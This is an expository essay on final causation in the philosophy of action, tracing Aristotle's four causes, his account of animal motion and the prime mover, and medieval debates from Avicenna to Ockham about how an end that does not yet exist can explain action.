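# Final causation as a model of action, from Aristotle to contemporary philosophy of action

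## What is a final cause, and what does it explain about action?

A final cause is the end, or goal, for the sake of which something happens or is done. The idea comes from the Greek philosopher Aristotle, who used it in the fourth century BC to explain how animals grow, how craftsmen make things and why people act as they do. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something and how to explain actions, still dispute the idea.

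Suppose a woman goes for a walk after dinner. Asked why, she might say that her doctor told her to, or that she is walking for her health. Both answers can be true. The doctor's advice is an efficient cause, something that starts a change or brings it about, as a push starts a ball rolling. Health is the final cause, what the walk is for. Much of the argument about final causes in action concerns how these two answers are related. "For her health" may name a cause in its own right, or it may be shorthand for something that came before the walk and prompted it, as the advice did.

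An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, as opposed to something that merely happens to the agent. Going out for the walk is an intentional action, and tripping on the kerb is not. Philosophers disagree about how to draw this line. In their introduction to the collection *Teleology*, Bernáth and Kodaj (2023) describe an argument by Ferenc Huoranszki that mainstream theories of action cannot draw it, but that goal-directedness can. A teleological explanation (from *telos*, Greek for "end") explains something by what it is for or what it is aimed at. Such explanations cover much more than intentional action. A heart, for example, pumps in order to move the blood, though it does not do so on purpose.

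### The four causes

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle says that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of answer. The casting of a bronze statue, the running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, has all four. The material cause is the bronze the statue is made of. The formal cause is the shape the bronze takes on, which explains what the thing is. The efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting, which the sculptor exercises. The final cause is the finished statue, because the sculptor makes the model, prepares the mould, and melts and pours the metal for its sake.

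Aristotle picks the sculptor's art, rather than the sculptor, as the efficient cause of a statue because most descriptions of the sculptor explain nothing about how the statue came about. If she is somebody's sister, then somebody's sister made the statue, but knowing this does not help anyone understand how it was made. The art does help, because it determines which steps lead from a lump of bronze to a statue. Treating the art as the efficient cause also means that one can explain each step of the casting by the statue it leads to, without mentioning what the sculptor believes or wants. This lets Aristotle use the same pattern of explanation for natural processes, in which nobody believes or wants anything.

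The word "cause" can mislead readers of Aristotle. It translates *aitia*, or the related form *aition*, and the lecture notes *The Four Causes* describe an *aition* as "something one can cite in answer to a 'why?' question". The terms came from the law. Leunissen (2007), in *The Structure of Teleological Explanations in Aristotle*, follows the historian of philosophy Michael Frede in tracing *aition* to the party responsible for some state of affairs and *aitia* to the accusation against that party. Philosophers since David Hume have mostly thought of causes as events that bring about other events. Aristotle counts bronze and shape as causes, and neither is an event, so his list looks confused to anyone who reads it as a list of causes in Hume's sense.

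For Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses, some things in the world account for others, and our explanations are good when they report this correctly. The four causes are therefore not just ways of talking. When Aristotle calls health a cause of walking, he means that health accounts for the walking, not only that people are satisfied with "to be healthy" as an answer. He does not mean that health physically pushes the walker. Because the kinds of cause differ, two things can be causes of each other without circularity. In Aristotle's example, hard work produces fitness, and fitness is what the work is for.

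Aristotle also connects an end with the good. That for the sake of which a thing is done is "what is best" as well as the end of the things that lead up to it, so an end is more than whatever happens to come last. He adds that it makes no difference here whether the good is real or apparent. Rain, by contrast, can have results that are not ends. It falls when warm air rises, cools and turns to water, and it may feed the corn or spoil the harvest, but in the example Aristotle discusses it does not fall in order to do either. He thinks teeth, however, do grow for the sake of something. Front teeth regularly come up sharp, for tearing, and molars broad, for grinding, and calling this a coincidence would leave the regular fit between the teeth and the animal's needs unexplained. This is an argument from the best available explanation rather than a proof that nature has ends, and a critic with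 another explanation of the regularity could resist it. The walker's case seems easier, since she can tell us what she is walking for.

### Aim and beneficiary

The phrase "that for the sake of which" has two senses. In *De Anima (On the Soul)*, Aristotle distinguishes "the end to achieve which" something is done from "the being in whose interest" it is done, in the standard English translation. The usual example is a doctor, who works for the sake of health as the aim and for the sake of the patient as the beneficiary. The beneficiary can be the agent or someone else. A man who walks to the pharmacy for his father's medicine aims at his father's recovery, and his father is the beneficiary, whereas the after-dinner walker is her own beneficiary. Someone can also benefit by luck from an action aimed at something else, as a shopkeeper does when the walker stops to shelter from the rain and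 buys an umbrella.

Almost all commentators take Aristotle's distinction this way, but he refers to it only five times and never explains it. Gelber, in *Two Ways of Being For an End*, proposes a different reading, based mainly on a passage about embryonic development in the *Generation of Animals*, where Aristotle illustrates two ways of being for the sake of something. A flute teacher is for the sake of the flute player in that the teacher's work is directed towards producing one, while a flute is for the sake of the player in that the player uses it. On this reading, the contrast is between an aim and the user of an instrument, and benefit is not part of it. Gelber grants that Greek grammar permits the traditional reading, since the dative case, which Aristotle sometimes uses to mark the second sense, can indicate the person in whose interest something is done, but her reading has the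 advantage of relying on examples Aristotle actually gives.

The choice between these readings matters little for action, because both keep the aim, which is what people normally mean when they call health the final cause of a walk. It does matter for god, who Aristotle holds is an end in only one of the two senses because he needs nothing. Something can thus be an end for others without gaining anything from what they do.

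### The walk after dinner

Aristotle takes his favourite example apart in the second book of the *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific proof. Why does one walk after supper? For one's health. Why is there a house? To keep one's belongings safe. In such cases, he remarks, to ask "why?" is the same as to ask "for the sake of what?". He then assigns letters to the parts of the first example:

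- C is walking after dinner.
- B is the food's not staying at the surface, at the mouth of the stomach.
- A is being healthy.

Walking after dinner makes the food go down, and the food's going down is healthy, so walking after dinner is healthy. This has the form of a syllogism, an argument that links two terms through a third, called the middle term, which here is the food's going down.

The form of this syllogism has troubled commentators since antiquity. Aristotle has just said that all four causes are shown through the middle term, yet here the end, health, is A rather than the middle term, B. Philoponus, a commentator of late antiquity, rebuked him for setting out the example badly and rearranged it. *Posterior Analytics II.11, 94b8-26* (Peramatzis 2019) reviews several modern repairs. W. D. Ross suggested that the man's desire for health really links him to the walk. Robert Bolton kept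 B as the middle term and identified the end with it, so that being healthy consists in certain foodstuffs moving downwards. Both proposals give the syllogism a clear middle term, but in Ross's version that term is an efficient cause, as he pointed out, and Bolton's version reduces the end to matter and motion.

Leunissen avoids the trouble by separating the kind of explanation from the kind of cause the middle term picks out. The explanation as a whole is teleological, since it shows how walking is for the sake of health. It shows this through a physical condition, the food's having gone down, and on her account nothing in Aristotle's text requires that condition to be the end itself. Peramatzis thinks the condition is the end, provided it is described by its role in the health of the whole body and not just as food moving. For someone who has just eaten, the food's going down is what being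 healthy amounts to, but only because this sort of digestion serves the health of the whole body.

Klaus Corcilius identifies a three-part structure underlying this disagreement, in a reading that Peramatzis reports and finds compatible with his own. In the walking example, health is the goal. The food going down is the realizer, the particular state of affairs in which the goal becomes real in these circumstances. Walking is the productive cause, which brings the realizer about. Corcilius holds that every genuine teleological explanation in Aristotle has these parts. In the house example, the goal is the safety of one's belongings, the realizer is a sound roof and walls around them, and the productive cause is the building work.

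An agent needs a realizer in order to act, because nobody can pursue health in general. A person who wants to be healthy has to find something that would count as health, or part of it, in her present situation, and then something she can do to bring it about. After a heavy dinner, she might take a walk. If she had a fever, she would do something else for the same goal.

The goal, health, explains why the walk is worth taking, while the walking itself gets the food down. Leunissen quotes a passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* in which Aristotle says that what is healthy, such as a walk, is the efficient cause of health's existing but not of its being good. Things that lead to an end get their goodness from that end. We can therefore ask what an action is for, then what that purpose is for, and still come to a stop after several steps. In another of Aristotle's examples, a man comes to get money,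 wants the money to pay a debt, and pays the debt so as not to act unjustly. Once we reach something he pursues for no further purpose, we understand why he came.

A goal also explains how an action is done. Peramatzis imagines someone who walks after dinner to exercise his legs or strengthen his heart. The walk also helps his digestion, but by coincidence, so digestion is not the walk's goal. Such a walk might well be faster, longer or steeper than one meant to aid digestion, and might even upset his stomach. If we know the walker's goal, we can understand his pace and route, and we know what would count as failure.

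### Three puzzles

Final causes later fell into disrepute, at least in the study of nature. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023) collects some early modern criticisms. Descartes found final causes useless in physics, and Francis Bacon said that the search for them, like a virgin consecrated to God, produces nothing. Thomas Hobbes mocked scholastic philosophers for explaining a stone's fall by its endeavour to be below, "as if stones and metals had a desire". His joke relies on a contrast with human beings, who do have desires and can recognise where they want to go. But three puzzles arise even for human action, where final causes might seem unproblematic.

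**The end does not yet exist when the agent acts.** When the woman puts on her coat, her dinner is still at the top of her stomach, and the state she is walking for lies in the future. Aristotle recognised this when he contrasted the walk with a war that the Athenians brought on themselves by attacking first. The attack came before the war it explains, whereas the walk comes before its end. If a cause has to exist before its effect, health cannot cause the walk. In a later book, which Peramatzis criticises, Leunissen accepts something close to this conclusion for Aristotle's natural science, denying that final causes are strictly causes there because they never come first in time. The reply is that this reads Hume's idea of a cause back into Aristotle. That is reasonable as interpretation, given how widely *aitia* applies, but it does not yet explain how something in the future can account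 for something in the present.

**The end may never exist.** Suppose the woman twists her ankle at the gate and has to go back in. She still went out for the sake of her health. This rules out one answer to the previous puzzle, that the end acts backwards in time. Kodaj, drawing on John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, points out that future events that never happen cannot cause anything. If ends acted from the future, every process directed at an end would have to reach it, and many do not. For example, if a foetus's development has a goal, an accident can cut that development short. Nor does it help to say that her recovery in some merely possible course of events causes the walk, because merely possible things seem to have no power to act. That is why one can comfort a child by pointing out that the bogeyman is not actually in the room.

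**The end seems to do nothing.** The doctor's advice, her memory of it, her wish to be well and the contraction of her muscles all help produce the walk. Health is not a further thing that pushes her. Aristotle himself denies that an end is active, and allows that health can be called active only metaphorically. A natural response is that her desire for health produces the walk. This would also deal with the other two puzzles, since the desire exists before she sets out and can move her even if she never gets past the gate. But a desire that moves her legs is an efficient cause, which leaves it unclear what health itself explains. Many philosophers accept that result. On the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action because the agent's mental states efficiently cause it in the right way. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, calls this the orthodox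 view and rejects it, arguing that we explain what people do by citing the value at which their conduct is directed.

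## How does a desired object move an animal, according to Aristotle?

Aristotle worked out in some detail how a desire gets an animal's legs to move. He came to the subject through a puzzle about animals in general, which *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion* (Coren, 2019) illustrates with a duck on a creek. The water carries a torn rag downstream, and the wind waves the branches on the bank. But the duck resists the current, climbs onto a rock, and then goes from rest to flying toward a particular spot, though nothing seems to push or pull it there.

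In the eighth book of the *Physics*, Aristotle raises the worry that if a resting animal can start to move with no outside cause, a universe entirely at rest could have done the same. He cannot accept this because he holds that there has always been motion, and he calls the behaviour of animals the greatest difficulty for his view. Part of his answer is that an animal is never still, even when it appears to be. It breathes and digests, and its surroundings act on it whether or not it notices. Coren adds that the duck depends on other things it does not control, such as water that resists the push of its feet.

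Later in the same book, Aristotle argues that nothing moves itself in the strict sense. Whatever heats something must already be hot, and whatever is becoming hot is not hot yet, so a thing that heated itself as a whole would be hot and not hot at the same time. He thinks the same is true of other changes. When we say that an animal moves itself, we must therefore mean that something in it moves the rest.

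His predecessors agreed, and they explained the two parts by saying that the soul is itself in motion and passes its motion on to the body. Aristotle cannot say this, because he thinks the soul is not a body, however fine, and has no size. For him, the soul is what makes a body alive, and it consists of capacities, such as those for taking in food, perceiving and thinking. A capacity cannot be pushed. He therefore has to explain how a soul that is never in motion can set a body moving, which is the question Klaus Corcilius puts at the centre of the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025).

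### From the object of desire to the limbs

The *Physics* also supplies the pattern for Aristotle's answer. Every motion involves a mover, an instrument and a thing that the mover moves with the instrument. When someone pushes off a boat with a pole, the pole moves the boat only because it is itself moving. A series of poles, each pushing the next, would still need something to start it, and Aristotle says this first mover must be unmoved.

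In the third book of *De Anima*, Aristotle asks what makes animals move from place to place. He argues in chapter 9 that it cannot be the capacity for nutrition, because plants have it and stay where they are, or perception, because some animals perceive but never leave their spot. Thought is not enough, because people sometimes see what they should do and follow their appetites instead. Desire does not seem to be enough either, because people with self-control want things and leave them alone. In chapter 10 he keeps both desire and thought, taking "thought" broadly enough to include imagination and perception. Both start from the object of desire, since practical thinking, like appetite, begins from something the agent wants.

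Suppose a thirsty dog sees a stream and runs to it. Aristotle's three places are then filled as follows:

- The unmoved mover is the object of desire, a good that the animal can achieve by acting. Here it is the water, as something to drink. It moves the dog because the dog perceives it, and it does not have to move in order to do so.
- The moved mover is desire. The dog's thirst becomes active when it sees the water, and its active thirst moves the dog.
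- The thing moved is the dog.

Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium* (*On the Motion of Animals*) repeats this scheme in its sixth chapter. It stresses that an object of thought moves an animal only if the object is an end "in the domain of conduct". A person can wish never to die or wish for a certain athlete to win, to use two examples from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but these wishes don't move anyone who sees no way to act on them.

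Corcilius argues that, strictly speaking, the first mover is the dog's awareness of the water in the stream, not the water itself. The water had no effect on where the dog went until the dog noticed it. Being aware of the water is an exercise of the soul's capacity to perceive, and Aristotle holds that the living animal undergoes changes when it perceives, while its soul does not. If that is right, the soul can start a motion without being in motion, as the puzzle required. This is in some tension with *On the Motion of Animals*, which calls sensation a change of quality. Resolving the tension requires attributing that change to the animal and not to its soul.

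On Corcilius's account, perceiving water can move a dog's legs because of the way nature has built animals. An animal's body is a tool for living, and it reacts to what the animal perceives in ways that tend to keep the animal alive. Perceiving something that suits the animal's nature is pleasant and leads to pursuit, while perceiving something harmful to it is painful and leads to avoidance. A pleasant object also produces heat inside the animal and a painful one produces a chill, and Aristotle identifies desire, considered as something bodily, with this heating or chilling.

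Aristotle explains how this heat becomes a push by appealing to the connate pneuma, a gas-like stuff that animals have by nature in the region of the heart. It expands with heat and contracts with cold, and so turns a change of quality into mechanical force. The force works the tendons and presses on the joints. Meanwhile, the change of temperature alters the flesh around the joints and prepares the joints to bend. This all happens almost at once, and the animal is not conscious of it.

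Aristotle compares animal movement to that of automatic puppets, in which one small movement releases the levers and the strings do the rest. Unlike a puppet's parts, he says, an animal's parts swell and shrink. A tiny change near the heart can have large effects further out, just as a small shift of the rudder swings a ship's prow. The thing that starts the movement need not be present, because thinking of something cold or frightening has some of the effect of meeting it. This is why people shudder at a mere idea.

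Corcilius rejects the view, held by some readers, that the connate pneuma is an ancient version of the pineal gland, the part of the brain where Descartes thought mind and body interact. Aristotle does not think perception and desire happen in a mind separate from the body, so he needs no organ to connect the two. The pneuma only has to turn heat into force.

The soul also has a mechanical role. A forearm can bend only if something at the elbow stays still, and a walker makes little progress in loose sand because the sand gives way. Aristotle infers that an animal needs a fixed point outside it to push against and another inside it. The elbow cannot be the inner point for the whole animal, because it can move with the upper arm. The point must be in the middle of the body, near the heart, and must support both sides at once. Aristotle argues that nothing with any size could do this, so the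 point must be the perceiving soul, which is located in the heart but has no extension. The argument is hard to accept now, but it shows how literally he meant "unmoved mover". The soul stays still while the limbs move, much as one side of a hinge stays still while the other turns.

Aristotle places the soul in the heart, so he has to explain how the feet do their part without it. In chapter 10 he compares an animal to a city with good laws. The king does not have to stand beside every official, because the officials do their work out of habit. Likewise, the parts of an animal do their work by nature.

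Chapter 11 contrasts action with movements such as the pounding of the heart. A person's heart may pound at the thought of something even though the person would prefer it not to. The person is aware of an object and the body reacts, but no desire connects the two. Aristotle treats the pounding as a movement of one part of the animal rather than something the animal does.

### The practical syllogism

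Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He answers with a comparison that later writers named the practical syllogism. Someone who puts together the two premises of a proof sees the conclusion at once. In the same way, someone who puts together a premise about the good and a premise about the possible acts at once. His shortest example concerns thirst:

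- The premise of the good is "I want to drink", which comes from appetite.
- The premise of the possible is "this is drink", which comes from perception, imagination or thought.
- The conclusion is that I drink.

The conclusion is the drinking itself, not the thought that I should drink. Neither premise would produce it alone. A thirsty man in a desert has the first premise but nothing to drink, and a man who is not thirsty may leave a full cup untouched. Even someone who has both premises will not drink if something prevents him, such as a friend holding his arm.

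Readers have traditionally taken the practical syllogism as a picture of deliberation, in which a person works out what to do and so has reasons for doing it. Another of Aristotle's examples fits this reading well. I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I ought to make a coat. I then reason backwards from the coat through what must come before it, until I reach a step I can take now, and I begin there. This looks like planning, since the coat is my reason for the last step, and each step is my reason for the one before it.

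Corcilius thinks the comparison instead describes what triggers motion. Whenever an animal desires a certain kind of thing and perceives one within reach, the perception makes the desire active, and the active desire moves the animal if it is strong enough. In the treatise, Aristotle is looking for a cause of movement shared by all self-moving animals, including insects, which do not deliberate. Human examples are still natural, because he often uses human beings in his zoology as the animals we know best.

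The text supports this reading well. Nobody in the drinking example deliberates, and Aristotle says that active desire takes the place of inquiry. He adds that the mind does not stop over an obvious premise, so a man who thinks that walking is good for people does not pause to consider that he is a person. Aristotle also says that we act quickly when we act without calculating. In *De Anima* III.11, he distinguishes the general opinion that a certain sort of person should do a certain sort of thing from the particular opinion that this is such a thing and I am such a person. He says that the particular opinion moves us, or that both do, with the general one more at rest. This fits a trigger, since the agent starts to act on recognizing that the occasion has come.

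The coat example is less of a problem for Corcilius than it first appears, because the same mechanism moves the coat-maker and the drinker once each has found something he can do here and now. The coat-maker has to reason to find it, whereas the drinker only has to look. But "trigger" leaves out that the coat-maker's premises show why the first step is worth taking, whereas a tap below the knee triggers a kick without showing that the kick is worth making. Corcilius grants that the desire and the awareness in a practical syllogism are closely related to the agent's reasons. He holds only that Aristotle is not using the comparison here to state those reasons, which seems right for a treatise on how animals move.

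### What the goal contributes

The chain from the dog seeing the stream to its legs moving includes awareness, desire, heat, pneuma and tendons, but not the goal, which is for the dog to have drunk.

Aristotle seems to confirm in *On Generation and Corruption* I.7 that a goal has no place in such a chain. He says that what starts a change is productive, but that the goal for the sake of which it happens is "not productive" (Reece's translation in *Aristotle's Four Causes of Action*). Health is therefore active only metaphorically. His reason is that a patient is becoming healthy while the doctor is treating them, but once health is present, the patient is already healthy. Health is the end state of the process, so it cannot also drive the process. Yet in *De Anima* he calls the object of desire the first of the movers.

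One way to reconcile these texts is to say that the object of desire moves an animal as a final cause. "Mover" would then be a wider term than "producer". The dog produces its own running, and the water moves the dog only in the sense that the dog runs for the sake of it. Reece takes this view as part of a larger proposal. Aristotle normally looks for four causes of a natural change, and he does so for sleep and for the generation of animals. Actions are natural changes too, so we should expect them to have four causes unless there is some reason why they do not. Reece identifies them in this way:

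| Cause | In an action | When the dog runs to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The body, which undergoes the change | The dog's body |
| Formal | The active desire or decision | Its thirst |
| Efficient | The agent | The dog |
| Final | The object of desire | The water, as something to drink |

Most interpreters agree that for Aristotle desires bring actions about as efficient causes, and Donald Davidson, the best-known modern defender of the causal theory of action, thought that Aristotle's view was roughly his own. Reece argues instead that a desire makes an action the kind of action it is. In the *Rhetoric*, for example, Aristotle says that taking something in secret is theft only if the taker decides to do it in order to harm the owner and keep the thing. In the *Politics*, what rebels desire makes their revolution democratic or oligarchic. According to Reece, the goal could not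 determine the kind of action because it does not exist yet and is not part of the action, whereas the active desire is part of the action and gives the agent a standard to work to. A builder can compare what she has built so far with what she wanted to build, and carry on if the house is unfinished.

Reece has to explain why Aristotle nonetheless calls decision an efficient cause of action, and he does so by comparing it to the art of building. Strictly, the builder builds the house, but she builds it as a builder and not as, say, a musician, so an exact statement of the efficient cause has to mention her art. Aristotle can therefore call the art an efficient cause in a looser sense, and Reece thinks he does the same with desire. This explanation works well for the *Rhetoric* and the *Politics*, which are concerned with what sort of thing someone has done. It works less well for *On the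 Motion of Animals*, where desire is the last cause before movement and, on its bodily side, a heating that makes the pneuma expand. Something that pushes the next thing in a series looks like an efficient cause in the ordinary sense. *De Anima* also gives desire the role that the pole had in the boat example.

If the first mover is instead the awareness of the object, as Corcilius holds, there is also no conflict with *On Generation and Corruption*. The dog's awareness of water exists before the dog runs, so it can be the efficient cause of the running. The goal remains unproductive, because the awareness of a goal is not the goal. The difficulty is that the subject of Aristotle's sentence in *De Anima* is the object of desire. Corcilius has to rely entirely on the phrase that follows, where Aristotle says that the object moves the animal by being thought of or imagined.

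The water acts on the dog's eyes and so helps to cause the dog's awareness of it, but it would act in the same way on the eyes of a dog that was not thirsty. This effect is ordinary efficient causation and has nothing to do with the water's being a goal. The thirsty dog differs in that drinking would be good for it, and Corcilius holds that final causes explain this goodness. In his view, they neither do nor undergo anything, and explain only why other things are good and hence desirable. He is generalising a point in the *Eudemian Ethics* about healthy things, which bring health into existence but get their goodness from it. *On the Motion of Animals* fits this view fairly well, since it says that a good moves an animal only so far as something else is for its sake.

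This division of labour is the tidiest of the three views, but I would expect a critic to object that it gives the goal no role. If awareness and desire produce every movement, the fact that drinking is good for the dog seems to make no difference to what it does. But Aristotle also needs to explain why the sight of water heats a thirsty dog and the sight of a stone does not. His explanation is that water is good for the dog and that the dog's body is arranged to react to what is good for it. The good therefore helps to explain why these perceptions lead to these movements, even though it is not a link in the causal chain. This explanation is most convincing for food, drink and danger. It is harder to believe that nature has arranged for people to react in the same way to the thought of paying a debt, and upbringing and reflection would have to account for much of that reaction.

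### The prime mover

Either view can be applied to the thirsty dog, because the dog has a goal and is aware of it. Aristotle's god, the prime mover, is a more revealing example. It always exists, so the objection that an end is still in the future doesn't apply to it, and Aristotle appears to say explicitly that it moves something by being an end.

Aristotle starts from the claim that time can have no beginning or end, since otherwise there would be a time before or after time. Time depends on motion, so motion is eternal too. Only circular motion can continue forever without a break, and Aristotle attributes it to the outermost sphere of the heavens, which carries the stars. The next step, as Proios (2020) sets it out in *The Cause of Cosmic Rotation in Aristotle's Metaphysics Λ.6-7*, is that whatever keeps the sphere turning cannot have a power that it might fail to use, because then the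 turning might stop. It must be wholly actual, and so unmoved. To explain how such a thing can move anything, Aristotle turns to desire in *Metaphysics* XII.7. Objects of desire and of thought "move without being moved", and the final cause "produces motion as being loved".

Most commentators have taken this at face value. Izaguirre Villanueva (2024), in *La causalidad del motor inmóvil en Aristóteles*, describes the history of this reading, relying on the work of Enrico Berti. The ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias gave the reading its classic form, in which the heaven has a soul, loves the prime mover, and imitates it by turning in a circle, because circular motion is the motion most like being unmoved. Thomas Aquinas and, in the twentieth century, W. D. Ross also accepted the final-cause reading. Ross held that god is the efficient cause of the heaven's motion only by being its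 final cause.

Theophrastus, who succeeded Aristotle as head of his school, already found the explanation incomplete. The prime mover's only activity is thinking, so if the sphere loves the prime mover, why does it rotate rather than think or stay still? Defenders of imitation answer that the sphere cannot be just like the prime mover, because it has a body, so it does whatever comes closest.

Proios finds this unsatisfactory. It is not obvious that rotation is more like pure thought than rest is, and Aristotle never says that the sphere imitates the prime mover. Where he clearly speaks of imitation in the cosmos, other things imitate the sphere, as when the elements copy its rotation by changing into one another in a cycle. Defenders of imitation cite *On the Heavens* II.12, which compares the heavenly bodies to people who need different amounts of exercise to be healthy, some of whom will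 never become healthy and settle for something less. But in that passage the outermost sphere reaches its good directly, with a single motion, and the bodies that settle for less are nearer the Earth.

Proios himself proposes that the sphere rotates in order to be a simple and fully actual substance, which is how Aristotle describes the prime mover just before he says that it causes motion as something loved. On this view, the sphere comes to resemble the prime mover, but it doesn't rotate for the sake of that resemblance. Proios compares it to someone who trains in order to be a good boxer. Being one would make him like Muhammad Ali, even if he wasn't training in order to be like Ali.

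Rotation suits this aim because a single circular motion can go on for ever. A body moving along a finite straight line must eventually stop or turn back, and turning back begins a second motion, whereas a body moving in a circle is always moving towards the point it is leaving. Because the sphere has always been turning, at every moment each part of it has just completed a circle. If the sphere rested, it would not be using its natural capacity to rotate, and so it would be less than fully actual. This explanation is a better answer to Theophrastus than imitation is.

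However, it makes the prime mover's contribution harder to see. The sphere now aims to be in a certain condition, and the prime mover is something else that is already in that condition. Proios compares the sphere and the prime mover to a child and its parent, since a child grows towards a form that its parent already has. But a parent also begets the child, and it is unclear what the prime mover does for the sphere that corresponds to this. Proios answers that the goodness of the prime mover's condition causes the rotation, which brings back the question of how goodness can cause anything.

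Berti concluded that the prime mover is an efficient cause. Izaguirre Villanueva recounts that Berti had accepted the usual reading for most of his life and changed his mind while studying *Metaphysics* XII for a 1996 symposium in Oxford. His main evidence comes from chapter 6, where Aristotle says there will be no motion unless something capable of moving or producing is actually at work. Aristotle there dismisses Plato's Forms, the eternal patterns that Plato thought ordinary things imitate, because they have no power to produce change. Berti points out that Plato's Form of the Good could attract things as well as any god could, so Aristotle would have had no reason to dismiss it if attraction were enough. Aristotle's remark in *On Generation and Corruption* that ends are not productive also supports this conclusion.

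On this reading, "as being loved" is a comparison, and the prime mover resembles a beloved person only in that it moves something without itself moving. Berti adds that the object of desire in *De Anima* is a good that an agent can achieve by acting, and nobody can achieve god. The sphere instead reaches a good of its own by rotating. At first Berti allowed that the prime mover is also an end for itself and loves itself. After critics found this ambiguous, he argued that the prime mover is only an efficient cause.

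Other specialists were not persuaded by Berti's reading. Carlo Natali replied that the Greek word for "capable of moving" can cover final causes as well as efficient ones. Berti answered that the next word, "capable of producing", cannot. André Laks then observed that the two words are joined by "or", so the prime mover might be the first without being the second. I think the lines about the two senses of "end" are a more serious obstacle for Berti. He takes Aristotle to deny there that the prime mover is an end for anything else. In Ross's translation, though, Aristotle denies only that an unchanging thing can benefit from what others do, and allows that an action can aim at it. Berti also conceded, in a course he taught in 2008, that Aristotle never explains how an immaterial mover acts on the heaven. By 2015 he acknowledged that few scholars had adopted his reading.

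How much we can learn about action from the prime mover depends on which of these readings is right. If Berti is right, the prime mover is not an example of an end moving anything. If Alexander is right, it moves the heaven much as water moves the dog, because the heaven has a soul that is aware of the prime mover and desires it. Proios leaves open whether the sphere has a soul, since its material might rotate by nature. If it has none, it moves for the sake of an end it is not aware of, which no animal in *On the Motion of Animals* does.

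Aristotle says in that treatise that the first heaven and an animal are moved partly in the same way and partly differently. The heaven moves forever, while an animal's motion has a limit, so the dog stops running when it reaches the stream. Another difference, which he does not mention there, is that the prime mover exists for as long as the heaven turns, whereas the dog's goal, having drunk, does not yet exist when the dog sets off.

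## How can an end that does not yet exist move anyone?

Medieval philosophers, writing first in Arabic and then in Latin, saw a dilemma in the fact that an end comes later than the action it explains. Pasnau (2001), in *Intentionality and Final Causes*, follows the debate from the eleventh century to the fourteenth and quotes the version that John Duns Scotus discussed around 1300. In this version, an end cannot exist while the agent pursues it, because the agent has not yet achieved it. But it must exist to cause the action, because what does not exist causes nothing.

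The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez put the dilemma in terms of time in *De causa finali in communi*, the twenty-third of his *Metaphysical Disputations* (1597). If an end influences what happens, it does so either before or after it comes to exist. Before it exists, it is nothing, so it cannot influence anything. Once it exists, the agent stops acting, so there is no action left for it to influence.

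Aristotle was not troubled in this way by ends that do not yet exist. Åkerlund's *Models of Finality* traces the difference to two assumptions that the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan made and Aristotle did not. Buridan thought that nothing has an end unless some mind intends it, and he distinguished sharply between what exists and what does not. For Aristotle, change realises a potential that a thing already has, so a seedling can be developing into a tree without any mind intending it.

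Pasnau adds that medieval writers looked for a particular thing that plays a direct part in producing a particular effect. If rain falls to make corn grow, they wanted to know how this year's crop, which has not yet come up, could affect today's weather. He doubts that they were simply confusing final causes with efficient ones, since scholastic philosophers carefully distinguished the kinds of cause.

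### The end in the mind

Avicenna, the Persian philosopher whose *Metaphysics* became the standard authority on final causes at Paris and Oxford, considered the objection that even if every act has an end, the end is the effect of all the other causes and so shouldn't be treated as a prior cause. He answered that an end can exist in reality or in the soul, and that it is a cause only as it exists in the soul. If you go out to meet a friend, the meeting has not yet happened, but it exists in your mind and sets the other causes to work. He therefore called the end "the cause of the causes" from one point of view and their effect from another.

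This sounds like saying that the thought of the meeting causes the walk, and the historian Anneliese Maier read Avicenna that way. Pasnau thinks Avicenna meant something stronger, but grants that he and Maier both rely on one text in translation. Avicenna believed that when someone thinks of a thing, its form, which makes it the kind of thing it is, exists in the person's soul. On this theory, the end itself is in the person's mind, not just a representation of it.

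Avicenna's answer works only if this theory of thought is correct. It also restricts ends to things that have minds or that a mind directs. An apple tree has no idea of apples, so if it blossoms for the sake of fruit, some other mind must have the idea of fruit. Avicenna and his Christian readers attributed that idea to God, but Aristotle thought a seedling grows toward its end by its own nature, without a mind directing it.

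Thomas Aquinas considered much the same objection in his thirteenth-century *Summa theologiae*. The objection is that a cause comes first by nature, whereas an end, as the word suggests, comes last. Aquinas replied that an end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. The finished house comes last, but the builder has it in mind before he lays a stone.

This reply is too short to settle whether the cause is the builder's thought or the house he is thinking about. Someone who thinks that only the thought is a cause could repeat it word for word. Pasnau believes Aquinas meant the house, because Aquinas kept calling the end itself a principle of human action and never said that the intention takes its place. Suárez read him the same way.

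Scotus tried to say more about how an end exists in thought. He said that anything someone thinks about has "objective being", which in medieval usage meant being as the object of a thought, nearly the opposite of what "objective" suggests today. A rose has this being in the intellect of anyone who thinks of it. An end therefore avoids both sides of the dilemma. It does not exist in the outside world, so the agent still has something to pursue, but it exists in thought, so it can be a cause. Scotus insisted that this existence was real, as he had to, since otherwise something that does not exist would be a cause.

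In *De causa finali in communi*, Suárez later answered Soncinas and Javelli, who had relied on objective being to give an end a real relation to its effect. He objected that being thought about puts nothing real into a thing. When an architect thinks of a house, something happens in the architect, but the house gains nothing. If Suárez is right, Scotus named the fact that people think about ends but did not find anything in the end that could make it a cause.

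### Ockham and Buridan

William of Ockham, writing in the early fourteenth century, at first held a view like Scotus's. He said the castle a builder imagines exists in the builder's mind as a kind of mental object. Later he mocked this "little world of objective entities" and held that acts of thinking could represent things without it. His main argument against Avicenna does not depend on this change of mind, because it applies even if the end also exists in the mind. Suppose a man takes a walk for his health. He walks for the sake of the health that exists in bodies, not health as it exists in his soul, which he already has simply by thinking of health.

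Ockham found support in an example from Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle. In the example, the bath in a person's soul makes the person want a bath outside the soul. Averroes concluded that the bath in the soul is an efficient cause of the desire, while the bath outside the soul is the end.

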